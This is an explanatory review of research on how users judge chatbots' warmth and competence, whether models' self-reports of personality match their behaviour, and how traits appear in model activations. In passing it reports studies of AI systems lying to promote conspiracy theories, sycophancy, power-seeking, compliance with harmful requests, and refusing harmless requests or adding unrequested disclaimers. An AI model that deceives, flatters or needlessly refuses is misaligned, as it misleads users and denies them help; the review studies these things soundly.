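People may believe an answer more readily because of how it is presented. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) found that information seems more credible in a conversation than in static text such as a Wikipedia page. Smaller cues have less consistent effects. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), people rated an assistant that called itself "I" instead of "the system" as more accurate and less risky, but only in one of the contexts tested. Adding a voice to the text made the system seem more human and more accurate.

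In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational style also raises trust in wrong advice. They randomly assigned 477 American adults to a more or a less conversational version of a health assistant called Aida. Participants thought they were helping to test a new product, but Aida followed a script so that the researchers could control exactly what everyone read. The more conversational version greeted people, made small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat and displayed its answers letter by letter, according to the Russian newspaper Век, *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026). Both versions included false claims. One was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, McVerry reports in the Penn State article *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers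 find* (2026).

Participants trusted the chatty version of Aida more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the "negative machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgements and don't pick up on emotions. Small talk weakened this belief, and people who held it less strongly trusted Aida more. But the chatty style did not make people see Aida as more accurate or objective.

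The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because the researchers assigned the style at random but only measured the belief about machines. People who already liked Aida may have been less inclined to call it mechanical.

The experiment also compared four ways of handling verification:

- no option to check the information
- a cue about verification that did not let people check anything
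- a button that people had to press to check the information before they could continue
- the same kind of button, which people were free to ignore

The cue by itself made almost no difference. People who checked the information rated it as much less credible and trusted Aida less. Of the 122 participants who were free to choose, 61 pressed the button. They may have been more sceptical from the start, so the group that had no choice gives a fairer test of the effect of checking.

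Every check in this experiment concerned false information, so the results don't show whether a verification tool helps people trust a chatbot when it is right or only makes them more suspicious. A tool would be of little use if it lowered trust in good and bad advice equally.

### From trust to reliance

Saying that you trust a chatbot is different from taking its advice. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) measured whether people took a chatbot's advice by giving 199 participants six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question. It was right half the time (for this question, bottlenose dolphins) and wrong half the time (Asian elephants). Participants could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

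About half of the participants got a neutral chatbot and the rest got a warm one. The researchers made the warm answers by rewriting the neutral ones, so the facts stayed the same. Fine-tuning a model for warmth might change the facts too. Each warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and closed with an offer to keep exploring the topic. Participants rated the warm version 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral version 4.78, so even the neutral chatbot seemed fairly warm.

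When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. The estimated effect was 0.72 on the log-odds scale (*p* = 0.030), which means the odds of accepting a wrong answer roughly doubled. Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth nudges people towards the chatbot's answer when they are uncertain, and they emphasize the result for wrong answers. But the estimate for right answers was almost as large, at 0.66, and just missed significance (*p* = 0.057). The simpler reading is that a warm style makes people a little more likely to accept whatever the chatbot tells them, which is harmful only when the chatbot is wrong.

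Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right, or on whether they checked. Agreement could rise without a matching drop in accuracy because each question had three wrong options, and some people who accepted the warm chatbot's wrong answer might otherwise have chosen a different wrong one. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest loss of accuracy.

Few participants seem to have been aware of any influence. When the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its warmth, and four of those cited it as a reason for distrust. One complained that the chatbot was often wrong despite being so cheerful.

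### Following the same people over time

All these experiments lasted a single session. In *Tool or Social Actor?*, Klein and Utz (2026) ran four waves of surveys with people who already used conversational AI, starting with 618 respondents and ending with 485. They asked whether users saw the AI more as a tool or as a social actor, how much they enjoyed using it, and how intelligent and credible it seemed.

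Within each wave, enjoyment and perceived intelligence statistically linked how people saw the AI to how credible they found it. The feeling of being with someone did so only in the first wave. Whether people mainly typed or talked to the AI did not affect credibility through any of these three factors.

Such links can arise just because people differ. If Anna gives her chatbot 6 out of 7 for both enjoyment and credibility in every wave, and Ben gives his 3 for both, then enjoyment predicts credibility perfectly across the two of them. But neither person's ratings ever change, so they give no evidence that enjoying a chatbot more would make either of them believe it more.

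Klein and Utz therefore used a model that separates each person's stable average from the fluctuations around it. They used it to test, for instance, whether someone who enjoys the AI more than usual in one wave finds it more credible than usual in the next. The links they had seen within waves did not appear in this test. Many of them may come from lasting differences between enthusiasts and sceptics.

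This does not contradict the experiments, in which researchers changed the chatbot and measured the result within minutes. Effects that fast could appear and fade between two waves of a survey. Many users' opinions may also have settled before the first wave, leaving few changes for the model to explain. Still, the survey is a reason not to assume that trust grows with each friendly conversation.

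### When trust follows accuracy and when it follows manner

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the odds that participants agreed with the chatbot were about three times as high when it was right as when it was wrong. They could check its answer against their own knowledge and other sources, and many did. Competence strongly affected trust in the study by Kadambi and colleagues, perhaps partly because anyone can see that a muddled or irrelevant reply is unhelpful.

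Trust is a poor guide to accuracy when a false answer reads as well as a true one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. Afterwards, people whose model argued for the theory trusted AI more, and found the model more informative, than people whose model argued against it. Competence can mislead here as easily as warmth, because a competent adviser would also make a fluent case with plenty of apparent evidence.

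The raisin reply is an example. It was clear and on topic, so the dog's owner could judge it only by its manner unless she checked other sources. Whether people check seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. Of the 199 participants in the study by Yazan and colleagues, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Those who generally trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open any. They also did better than others when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong.

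## Whether user ratings, self-reports and behaviour agree

Researchers can build an agent simpler than a chatbot, give it a known motive, and check whether the impressions of people who interact with it match that motive. They can't check users' impressions of a chatbot this way because nobody can look up its disposition.

### Agents with motives set in training

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2024) used a game called Coins in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*. Two players of different colours move around a small room collecting coloured coins. Any coin earns its collector one point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour also loses that player two points. A selfish player therefore collects every coin within reach, but the pair scores highest when both collect only their own colour.

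The researchers trained one neural network to maximise only its own reward and another to aim for an even split, using the same target angles (0° and 45°) as their earlier token-giving game. They also made a clumsy version of each by replacing about half of its moves with random ones. In three studies, 501 people played with these four agents for money and rated them from 1 to 5. Ratings for "warm" and "well-intentioned" made up the warmth score, and ratings for "competent" and "intelligent" made up the competence score.

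The ratings followed the agents' settings much more closely for motive than for skill. In the first study, the published test statistics imply that an agent's motive accounted for almost half of the variation in warmth ratings, once other measured influences are set aside. Clumsiness accounted for about 6% of the variation in competence ratings. In the third study, where each participant met a single agent for one minute, the figures were about 26% and 11%. People may have noticed selfishness more readily because it cost them money.

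The first two studies asked participants which of two agents they preferred. The third let them choose whether to play the next round with the same agent or alone. The table shows how much of the variation in these preferences each kind of information explained. The third study used a different statistic, so its figures are comparable only with each other.

| Study | Participants | Participant's score | Which agents they met | Warmth and competence ratings |
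|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 36% | 36% | 44% |
| 2 (no one could lose points) | 99 | 21% | 40% | 50% |
| 3 (choice of partner) | 301 | 10% | 19% | 24% |

Participants' impressions of the agents predicted their preferences better than the score did, and better than knowing which agents they had played with. Two people can have quite different rounds with the same agent, and each judges it by their own rounds. But participants rated the agents just before stating a preference, so some may have chosen the agent they had just rated highly to be consistent.

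Participants' preferences depended mostly on perceived warmth. In the third study, each extra point of perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would play with the agent again, and warmth still predicted the choice after the researchers accounted for score. Perceived competence slightly lowered preferences in the first two studies and made no detectable difference in the third. Wu's group found the reverse for language models, where competence predicted continued use more strongly than warmth did. The games probably explain the difference, because a skilful selfish player takes more of the participant's coins, whereas a chatbot's skill usually helps the user.

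Coins also makes it easy for people to judge an agent, because its motive shows in almost every round and anyone it harms loses points immediately. The dog's owner had no such immediate sign of harm when her chatbot recommended raisins.

### Chatbots with assigned personalities

In *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) created 500 chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o and assigned each a personality. Each chatbot answered several personality questionnaires, and one user talked with it and rated its personality. The study illustrates what psychologists call the *validity* of a measure, which is whether it measures what it is meant to measure.

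The questionnaires had good convergent validity, meaning that different measures of the same trait agreed. Scores for the same trait on different scales correlated at about 0.85. But a chatbot instructed to be agreeable can draw on the same instructions each time it fills in a form, so this agreement is less impressive than it seems.

Discriminant validity means that measures of *different* traits don't correlate too strongly. Suppose two agreeableness scales correlated at 0.85, but agreeableness also correlated at 0.80 with conscientiousness. The scales would mostly be measuring one thing, perhaps how good an assistant the chatbot claims to be. A halo effect causes the same problem in users' ratings.

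To test criterion validity, or agreement with an outside standard, the study compared chatbots' self-reports with the impressions of users who had talked with them. The correlation was 0.58 for agreeableness and below 0.5 for every other trait. Self-reports were also only weakly related to the quality of the interaction, which is a test of predictive validity. These figures come from the paper's first version, from November 2024. The August 2025 revision, which Zou and colleagues presented at the language-modelling conference COLM, reaches the same conclusion.

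A correlation of 0.58 may be closer to the maximum than it looks, because one person's rating is a noisy measure. In general,

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

where reliability is the correlation a measure would have with a repeat of itself. If two users rating the same chatbot would agree at 0.5, even a perfect self-report could correlate with one user's rating at only √0.5, or 0.71. Some of the disagreement in this study is therefore probably disagreement among users. And where a user and a chatbot disagree about its personality, the correlation doesn't reveal which of them is wrong.

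### Testing self-reports against behaviour

What a model does is a better standard than what one user thinks of it. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 language models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-control, then ran them through behavioural tests adapted from psychology:

- **Risk-taking:** the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards win points and bad ones lose them.
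- **Social bias:** it pairs words such as "good" and "bad" with names typical of different social groups.
- **Honesty:** it answers factual questions, some of them about invented things, and states its confidence twice. An honest model's confidence matches its accuracy and stays the same on review.
- **Sycophancy:** it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion attached. Switching sides counts as sycophancy.

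The honesty test measures something narrower than honesty, which is whether a model is aware of what it knows. A model could have that awareness and still lie about what it knows.

Research on people predicts the direction of many links between traits and behaviour. For example, more agreeable people conform more. In the models, only about 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the same direction as in people, where chance would give 50%. Larger models matched the human direction somewhat more often. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B did so in 82% of cases, but it was the only model that clearly beat chance.

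One weakness of these results is that Han and colleagues tested each model by comparing repeated runs of it, with different opening instructions and different amounts of randomness in its choice of words. This is like checking whether Anna takes more risks on the days when she calls herself adventurous. If a model's disposition barely changes from run to run, its self-reports have almost no variation to predict, however accurate they are.

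In a second experiment, the researchers deliberately changed models' self-reports by telling them to play an agreeable persona. Self-reported agreeableness rose enough to reliably distinguish the models given this instruction from those without it. Sycophancy rose little or not at all, depending on how the researchers worded the persona. This is good evidence that an instruction can change a model's self-description without changing its behaviour to match. It isn't quite proof of inconsistency, though, because a kind person can stand by a moral judgement when a friend disagrees.

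### Asking about one behaviour at a time

The same researchers and one new colleague argued in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) that the questionnaire was partly to blame. Even in people, broad traits predict specific actions poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. They turned to questionnaires based on the *theory of planned behaviour*, which holds that people act on intentions, and that intentions depend on their attitude to the act, what they think others expect, and how much control they feel they have. These questionnaires name the exact behaviour. Instead of "I see myself as someone who is cautious", an item might read "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

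The researchers tested 11 models on the same four kinds of task. In one condition, a model filled in the questionnaire and did the task in the same conversation. In the other, it did them in separate conversations, so it had no record of its answers when it did the task. The last column below shows how closely a model's behaviour matched between the two conditions.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour across the two conditions |
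|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the average correlation for the first three tasks was 0.40, which is in the human range. For Big Five traits on the same tasks, it was at most 0.07. Including the social bias task lowers the 0.40 average to 0.25. On that task, the more firmly a model stated its intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its answers were. Kocielnik and colleagues expected a mismatch there because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. A strong negative correlation is still informative, but only to someone who knows in advance to reverse the answers.

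The link between self-reported sycophancy and sycophantic behaviour disappeared when the questionnaire and the behavioural test were in separate conversations. The models' self-reports were fairly similar in both conditions (0.59), so the change was mainly in their behaviour. Filling in a questionnaire about deferring to others seems to act as a hint that the model then follows. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link overall with separate conversations. Giving models detailed personas made their self-reports more stable but didn't restore the link for any of the other nine.

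The separate conversations are the relevant test for predicting what a chatbot will do for its users, because users such as the dog's owner who asked about raisins don't first have the chatbot fill in a form about its intentions.

### Comparing one model with another

Someone choosing between two chatbots may want to know whether the one that describes itself as more cautious also behaves more cautiously. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with items written for language models, covering habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. Weak agreement between self-reports and behaviour therefore could not be explained by the use of a questionnaire designed for people.

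Each of 25 models answered 300 items 30 times. Factor analysis of the answers gave five dimensions: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The items within each scale agreed closely, scoring at least 0.93 out of 1 on a standard measure of consistency. The models also wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 on the same five dimensions.

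Self-reports and human ratings correlated at 0.09 on average. The human ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of a panel of AI judges, so the raters were not simply guessing. Noise in the human ratings limited the possible correlations to between 0.55 and 0.78, far above 0.09. Agreement was highest for verbosity, at 0.40. For guardedness, the trait people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

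High consistency is therefore not evidence that self-reports are accurate. A model that always calls itself cautious will look consistent whether or not it is cautious. The self-reports were also inconsistent across question formats. Questions about general habits and questions about short scenarios ranked the models in unrelated orders, although both covered the same tendencies.

Contreras also found that self-reported responsiveness (roughly, being a helpful and engaged assistant) correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. A study that used AI judges instead of people might therefore have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate. This is a reason for caution more than an established bias, because it rests on 25 models and a single uncorrected test (*p* = 0.04).

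Self-reports match behaviour slightly better when the questions are more concrete. *AgentHabit* (2026) compared 14 models' answers about their own working habits with what they did in everyday tasks. One of its 23 multiple-choice questions was about how the assistant responds when it cannot meet all of a user's constraints. The option a model chose most often matched its most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, against 33.3% for random guessing, which is about a quarter of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy. A model could also beat random guessing with no knowledge of itself, by describing what AI assistants usually do.

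### One model in several settings

If self-reports are unreliable, researchers can measure behaviour directly, but they have to choose which situations to test. For *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,200 scenarios covering 20 patterns of behaviour, including organisation, financial risk, obedience and modesty. Each scenario offers two sensible ways to act. For organisation, a model might start with a loose arrangement and adjust it, or set up fixed categories first. Neither option is obviously right, so a model can't do well just by choosing what sounds virtuous.

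Each scenario had one of four settings, in which the model decided what it would do itself, advised a user on everyday life, advised on how to approach a task, or carried out the task. A model's profile is a set of percentages, one for each of the 20 patterns, showing how often the model chose a given side.

These profiles differed from the models' questionnaire scores by 22.7 percentage points on average. The largest gap, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset. Models often reported more of this than they showed. But the comparison exaggerates the conflict, because the two scales measure different things. A model that answers "agree" to every item about being organised scores 4 out of 5, or 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. If it then picks the organised option every time, its behaviour scores 100, which leaves a gap of 25 points even though the model described itself correctly.

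The evidence on stability doesn't have this problem. When Liu and colleagues split the scenarios within a setting into two halves, the profiles from the halves correlated at 0.93 on average. The measurements are therefore repeatable, but they may not distinguish one model from another. Two models that are both organised, modest and careful with money would produce similar profiles, so the profile from either half of one model's scenarios would also resemble the other model's.

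The average correlation between profiles from different settings was 0.76. The two kinds of advice gave the most similar profiles (0.89), while first-person choices and tasks correlated at only 0.63. Measurement noise explains little of this drop, because full-length profiles have an estimated reliability of about 0.96, and correcting for noise raises 0.63 only to about 0.65. A model's first-person choices therefore reflect a partly different tendency from the one it shows when doing a job. For a typical pattern, a model's rate differed by 23.4 points between the settings where it was highest and lowest.

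Liu and colleagues could shift many of these tendencies by changing the model's activations, so the differences between settings don't mean that the tendencies are superficial. But they studied open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, which are several generations behind the current best. Newer models may be more or less consistent.

### The dimensions of behaviour

Researchers have applied factor analysis to what models do as well as to how they seem to users.

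The largest attempt uses records of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 such records and analysed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models. From each record they extracted 318 features, such as how often the agent plans after checking its work, or the percentage of its words that express certainty. They adjusted these for the task and for the software that ran the agent, and kept a feature only if it passed three tests:

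- A model showed it reliably within one kind of task.
- Differences between models carried over to other kinds of task, with an average correlation of at least 0.3.
- At least 10% of the remaining variation lay between models.

Of the 318 features, 179 passed the first test. Another 61 of these dropped out at the second because they did not carry over between tasks, and 79 survived all three. Factor analysis then reduced the survivors to six dimensions:

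| Dimension | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Planful | States a plan at almost every step |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before acting |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with interjections such as "Great" |
| Absolutist | Uses many words such as "never", "all" and "always" |

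The features measure less than the dimension names imply. "Responsible" measures polite, collaborative wording, which is closer to the friendly side of warmth than to responsibility. Models that scored higher on it succeeded at their tasks slightly less often (−0.31), perhaps because older models are more polite and less capable. "Planful" was the only dimension positively associated with success (0.38). None of the six dimensions could reflect whether an agent lies or causes harm, because no feature measures either.

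Zhao and colleagues also compared the six dimensions with the models' Big Five self-reports. Among pairs that should match, such as conscientiousness and planfulness, no correlation was statistically significant or stronger than 0.20, and the strongest was in the opposite direction to the one expected. This agrees with the result from Contreras's purpose-built questionnaire, even though Zhao and colleagues measured behaviour on real tasks and without human raters.

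A second analysis changes models on purpose. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, took 24 traits, including several that matter for safety, and raised them one at a time. They did this by instruction, by example or by further training, and had an AI judge score the model on all 24 after each change. Three factors accounted for about half of the variation:

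- power-seeking, together with grandiosity and sycophancy
- caring, as opposed to spite
- honesty and humility, together with cooperation

Caring and honesty fell on separate factors, much as sociability and morality did in judgements of people. More surprisingly, sycophancy was grouped with power-seeking rather than caring in this analysis, although users may well experience flattery as warmth.

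The factors appeared in all three models studied, though two of those are the same model before and after it was trained as an assistant. An AI judge can also have a halo effect, such as giving a spiteful reply low marks for honesty as well, which would make traits look more correlated than they are. Hunter and colleagues removed test questions that seemed to measure more than one trait, which should reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

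Correlations between traits in people were a limited guide to how fine-tuning a model for one trait would affect its other traits. Predictions based on them had a correlation of only 0.32 with the actual effects, while the effects in the three models correlated with each other at 0.69. For example, training for cooperation made models less caring towards users and more willing to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what we would expect from human psychology. The models also had limited success predicting their own changes. They were right about the direction in which each trait would move 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 5.5, which predicted the same changes without seeing any results.

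### What each measure is good for

Users' impressions of a chatbot are the natural measure for predicting what users will do, such as whether they keep using it. These impressions can also show how the chatbot behaves if its behaviour is visible and has quick effects, as in Coins.

Self-reports are easy to collect, and a specific question sometimes yields a useful answer. But they work for only some behaviours and some models. Researchers can find out which only by testing the behaviour itself, and that test is a better measure than the self-report.

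Behavioural tests predict behaviour best in settings that resemble the test. Averaging several settings into one trait score can hide differences that matter to users. Suppose chatbot A takes the cautious option in 90% of cases when it gives advice and in 30% when it carries out tasks, while chatbot B takes it in 60% of both. Both would score 60% for caution overall. A dog owner asking whether her pet can eat raisins would be safer with A, but she would do better with B if she wanted an agent to manage her bank account.

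## Warmth and competence in a model's activations

Researchers can test a model's behaviour only in the situations they think of, but they can record its activations for any text it processes. If those activations reflect traits such as warmth, they might reveal tendencies that no test has triggered. Researchers would need to know which activations go with which trait, and whether the trait belongs to the model or to someone it is reading or writing about.

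### Extracting a trait direction

In 2025, Runjin Chen and four colleagues published a method for finding trait directions, which Beckmann and Butlin describe in *Where is the Mind?* (2026). Chen's group told a model to display a trait in some replies and suppress it in others, then compared the activations. They found directions for seven traits, including sycophancy, optimism and humour.

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, adapted the method to cover hundreds of traits. They treated each trait as a scale between two opposite poles, such as "joyful" and "miserable", and worked with Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. For each scale, they took these steps:

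1. Another model writes ten situations in which people at the two poles would act differently. An AI judge checks that the situations name neither pole and don't favour one kind of response.
2. Qwen says what it would do in each situation while playing a character from one of the poles. For "cunning", for example, it plays Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*. Five characters per pole and three attempts at each situation give 150 replies per pole.
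3. The AI judge scores every reply from 0 (strongly one pole) to 100 (strongly the other). The researchers keep a reply only if it falls clearly on the intended side, below 30 or above 70. They drop the scale if either pole has fewer than ten usable replies.
4. The researchers take the activations from layer 20 of the model's 28 layers and average them over all the text fragments in a reply, which gives 3,584 numbers per reply. Then they average these lists over all the replies at each pole.
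5. They subtract one pole's average from the other's.

If **a**₁, **a**₂ and so on are the activations for the *m* replies at pole A, and **b**₁, **b**₂ and so on are those for the *n* replies at pole B, the trait direction is

**h** = (**b**₁ + … + **b**ₙ)/*n* − (**a**₁ + … + **a**ₘ)/*m*

Suppose each reply gave only two numbers instead of 3,584. Three cold replies have activations (0, 3), (1, 1) and (2, 2), which average (1, 2). Three warm replies have (3, 7), (4, 5) and (5, 6), which average (4, 6). The direction from cold to warm is (4, 6) − (1, 2) = (3, 4).

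To measure how warm a new text is, researchers *project* its activations onto this direction. They multiply the matching numbers, add up the products, and divide by the length of the direction:

position = (**a** · **h**) / |**h**|

The length of (3, 4) is √(9 + 16) = 5, so a text with activations (5, 5) has the position (5 × 3 + 5 × 4)/5 = 7. This is close to the average warm reply, at 7.2, and far from the average cold one, at 2.2. A text with activations (9, 2) also has the position 7, although it is far from (5, 5) in the plane. Projection discards every difference at right angles to the direction, so two texts with the same warmth score can differ in many other ways.

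Geng and colleagues added fictional characters to the original method because Qwen often failed to act out unpleasant traits when the instructions gave only the trait word. With only the trait word, 18 of the 54 scales with one harmful pole had too few usable replies at that pole. All 54 had enough when the instructions also named a character. The researchers attribute the failures to alignment training, which teaches models to decline harmful requests.

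Four people checked a sample of 100 replies without knowing which pole Qwen was supposed to be playing. Among the replies the AI judge would have kept, their majority view matched the intended pole for 79%, was unclear for 15%, and was the opposite pole for 6%. The directions therefore come from somewhat noisy examples, though averaging over many replies reduces the noise.

### Comparing the model's traits with people's

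Subtracting any two averages gives a direction, even if it has nothing to do with the trait. Geng and colleagues therefore checked whether the directions for different traits relate to each other as the traits do in people's judgements.

The human judgements come from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters they know, for example by placing Hermione Granger on a scale from "cowardly" to "brave". The data contain 77 million ratings from 3.4 million anonymous participants. For each pair of traits, the researchers calculated the correlation between average ratings across 2,000 characters. A high correlation between "kind" and "forgiving" would mean that the characters people find kind are usually also the ones they find forgiving. The correlations are stable across participants. When the researchers randomly split the participants into two halves, the two sets of correlations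 agreed at 0.998.

For the model, the researchers calculated the correlation between the 3,584 numbers in one trait's direction and those in another's. They had usable directions for 385 scales, which form 73,920 pairs. Each pair had one correlation from people and one from the model. The *matrix correlation* measures how closely these two sets agree. The table below illustrates this with three traits and invented figures.

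| Pair of traits | People | Model | Model, with the labels "kind" and "clever" swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly and kind | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Friendly and clever | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Kind and clever | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The "People" and "Model" columns rise and fall together, so they correlate almost perfectly even though the model's figures are lower. Swapping two of the model's labels lowers the correlation to −0.71.

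In the real data, the matrix correlation was 0.77. An ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence because the pairs overlap. If "friendly" goes with "kind" and "kind" goes with "generous", then "friendly" probably goes with "generous" too. The researchers instead used a permutation test, which repeats the label swap from the table on a large scale. They shuffled all 385 labels on the model's side 10,000 times and recalculated the correlation after each shuffle. The shuffled correlations clustered around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.004, and none came near 0.77.

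The test rules out chance, but a better-than-chance match is unsurprising in a model trained on vast amounts of human writing, which should have picked up that friendly people tend to be kind. To check whether the match goes beyond near-synonyms such as "warm" and "friendly", Geng and colleagues grouped scales that people treat as almost interchangeable and left out every pair within a group, about a fifth of all pairs. The correlation fell only to 0.71.

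The choice of characters is a more serious problem, because the researchers picked them using the same human ratings. If people rate the same characters highest on "kind" and "forgiving", Qwen plays those characters for both traits, and the two directions may resemble each other for that reason alone. Overlap was common, since only 877 characters filled roughly 3,850 roles.

The extraction that used only trait words avoids this problem. On the 220 traits for which every version of the method worked, its correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.78 when the instructions also named characters. Most of the match therefore doesn't depend on the characters. But 0.64 is the safer figure, because the characters were chosen using human ratings, which may explain some of the difference.

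### The two largest components

In a principal component analysis of the 385 directions, two components accounted for 37% and 22% of the variation, and no other reached 10%. The first resembles competence, since the scales with the most weight on it include knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy and vague–precise. The second resembles warmth, and its heaviest scales include warm–cold, friendly–unfriendly, cruel–kind and forgiving–vengeful. Geng and colleagues note that these components closely match the two axes that Rosenberg's group found in 1968.

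The matrix correlation was still 0.61 after the researchers removed the competence component from every direction, so the agreement with people doesn't depend only on that component.

The match with human judgement is less close in the details. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (Prama, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) lists the main axes, taken from earlier work, of human ratings from the same quiz. The largest accounts for 24% of the variation and runs from weak, incompetent and lazy to powerful, capable and purposeful. The second accounts for 20% and runs from safe, virtuous and humble to dangerous, corrupt and arrogant. The third accounts for 15% and runs from serious to playful.

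The second human axis is mostly about morality, but the model's second component also includes scales that have more to do with mood, such as sunny–gloomy and grumpy–cheery. A high score on this component could therefore come from cheerfulness as easily as from good intentions. The separate directions for scales such as cruel–kind would be better for finding harmful traits.

Honesty may belong to the competence component rather than the warmth component. The factual–exaggerating scale, which is close to honesty, is among the scales with the most weight on competence. Wu's group found something similar in users' ratings of language models, where "trustworthy" grouped with "intelligent" and "efficient".

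### Judging characters by their lines

The directions come from replies to invented situations, so they might capture features of those replies and fail on other kinds of text. To test this, Geng and colleagues collected lines from Wikiquote for 256 characters that Qwen had not played during the extraction, with at least 300 words per character. They ran the lines through the model, averaged the activations, and correlated the averages with each trait direction. Correlation works much like projection but ignores the overall size of the activations. This gave each character 385 trait scores, which they compared with people's ratings of that character.

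The median correlation was 0.33 across all traits and 0.40 across the 195 traits whose relations to other traits had best matched people's. The profile of Michael Corleone from *The Godfather* agreed with people's ratings at 0.77. The lines contain almost no trait words, so the scores can't simply reflect words such as "cruel".

Two other explanations are harder to exclude. Although Qwen had not played these characters, its training data probably included text about many of them. Its activations on a famous line from *The Godfather* may therefore reflect Michael Corleone's reputation as well as the line itself.

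The scores might also be much the same for every character. If people rate most fictional characters as brave and interesting, and the method scores every text that way, the correlations would be positive for nearly every character even though the method couldn't tell one from another. Geng and colleagues ran another permutation test here, but they shuffled the traits and kept each character's lines with that character's ratings. Comparing each character's lines with a different character's ratings, such as Corleone's lines with Aladdin's ratings, would show how much of the 0.33 is specific to the character.

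On the 195 better-matched traits, 18 of the 256 characters had negative correlations. The researchers attribute all of these to a difference between how a character talks and what the character is like, and they describe three cases:

| Character | How the lines scored | How people rate the character |
|---|---|---|
| Little John (*Robin Hood*) | Cold and self-interested | A warm companion |
| Aladdin (*Aladdin*) | Studious and disciplined | Spontaneous, a goof-off |
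| Denny Crane (*Boston Legal*) | Focused and precise | Absent-minded, a lawyer in decline |

Viewers of the films know that Little John is loyal from what he does, though his lines alone are blunt. The raisin reply has the opposite problem, because its wording is kind and confident but its advice is dangerous. Its activations would probably score well on both warmth and competence, for the same reasons it impressed the dog's owner.

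### How models represent their users

A chatbot's activations may also reflect what sort of person seems to have written the prompt. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) looked for warmth and competence in how three small open models represent a prompt's author. These traits would be the user's, not the model's, so a model could represent its user as cold and still reply warmly.

Deas and McKeown first had each model write about 275,000 messages from imaginary users with particular traits. One message from a "caring, unintelligent" user begins "hey i dont no alot bout computors". When people compared pairs of messages, their judgments largely matched the intended traits, with a kappa of 0.75 for warmth and 0.60 for competence.

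The researchers then gave each message back to the model that had written it and asked for its impression of the user. The answers matched the intended trait only 48% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models tended to call the user warm and competent regardless of the message. When the question was about "the author" of a text, accuracy rose to 60% to 81%.

The activations were more informative. Deas and McKeown trained *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of activations, with the weights chosen to best separate two groups of texts. The best probes identified intended warmth with 80% to 90% accuracy and intended competence with 75% to 85%. At most layers, they also did better than a classifier based only on which words each message contained.

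The probe scores predicted some features of the models' replies to 2,000 real prompts. Prompts that scored as warmer or more competent received replies that an AI judge rated more highly. Prompts that scored as less competent received replies with more hedging words, which express uncertainty. By the published estimates, a prompt scored as certain to come from a competent author would get roughly a third to a half as many hedging words as one scored as certain to come from an incompetent author. These are only correlations, and a clearly written question is easier to answer well whatever the model's activations represent about its author.

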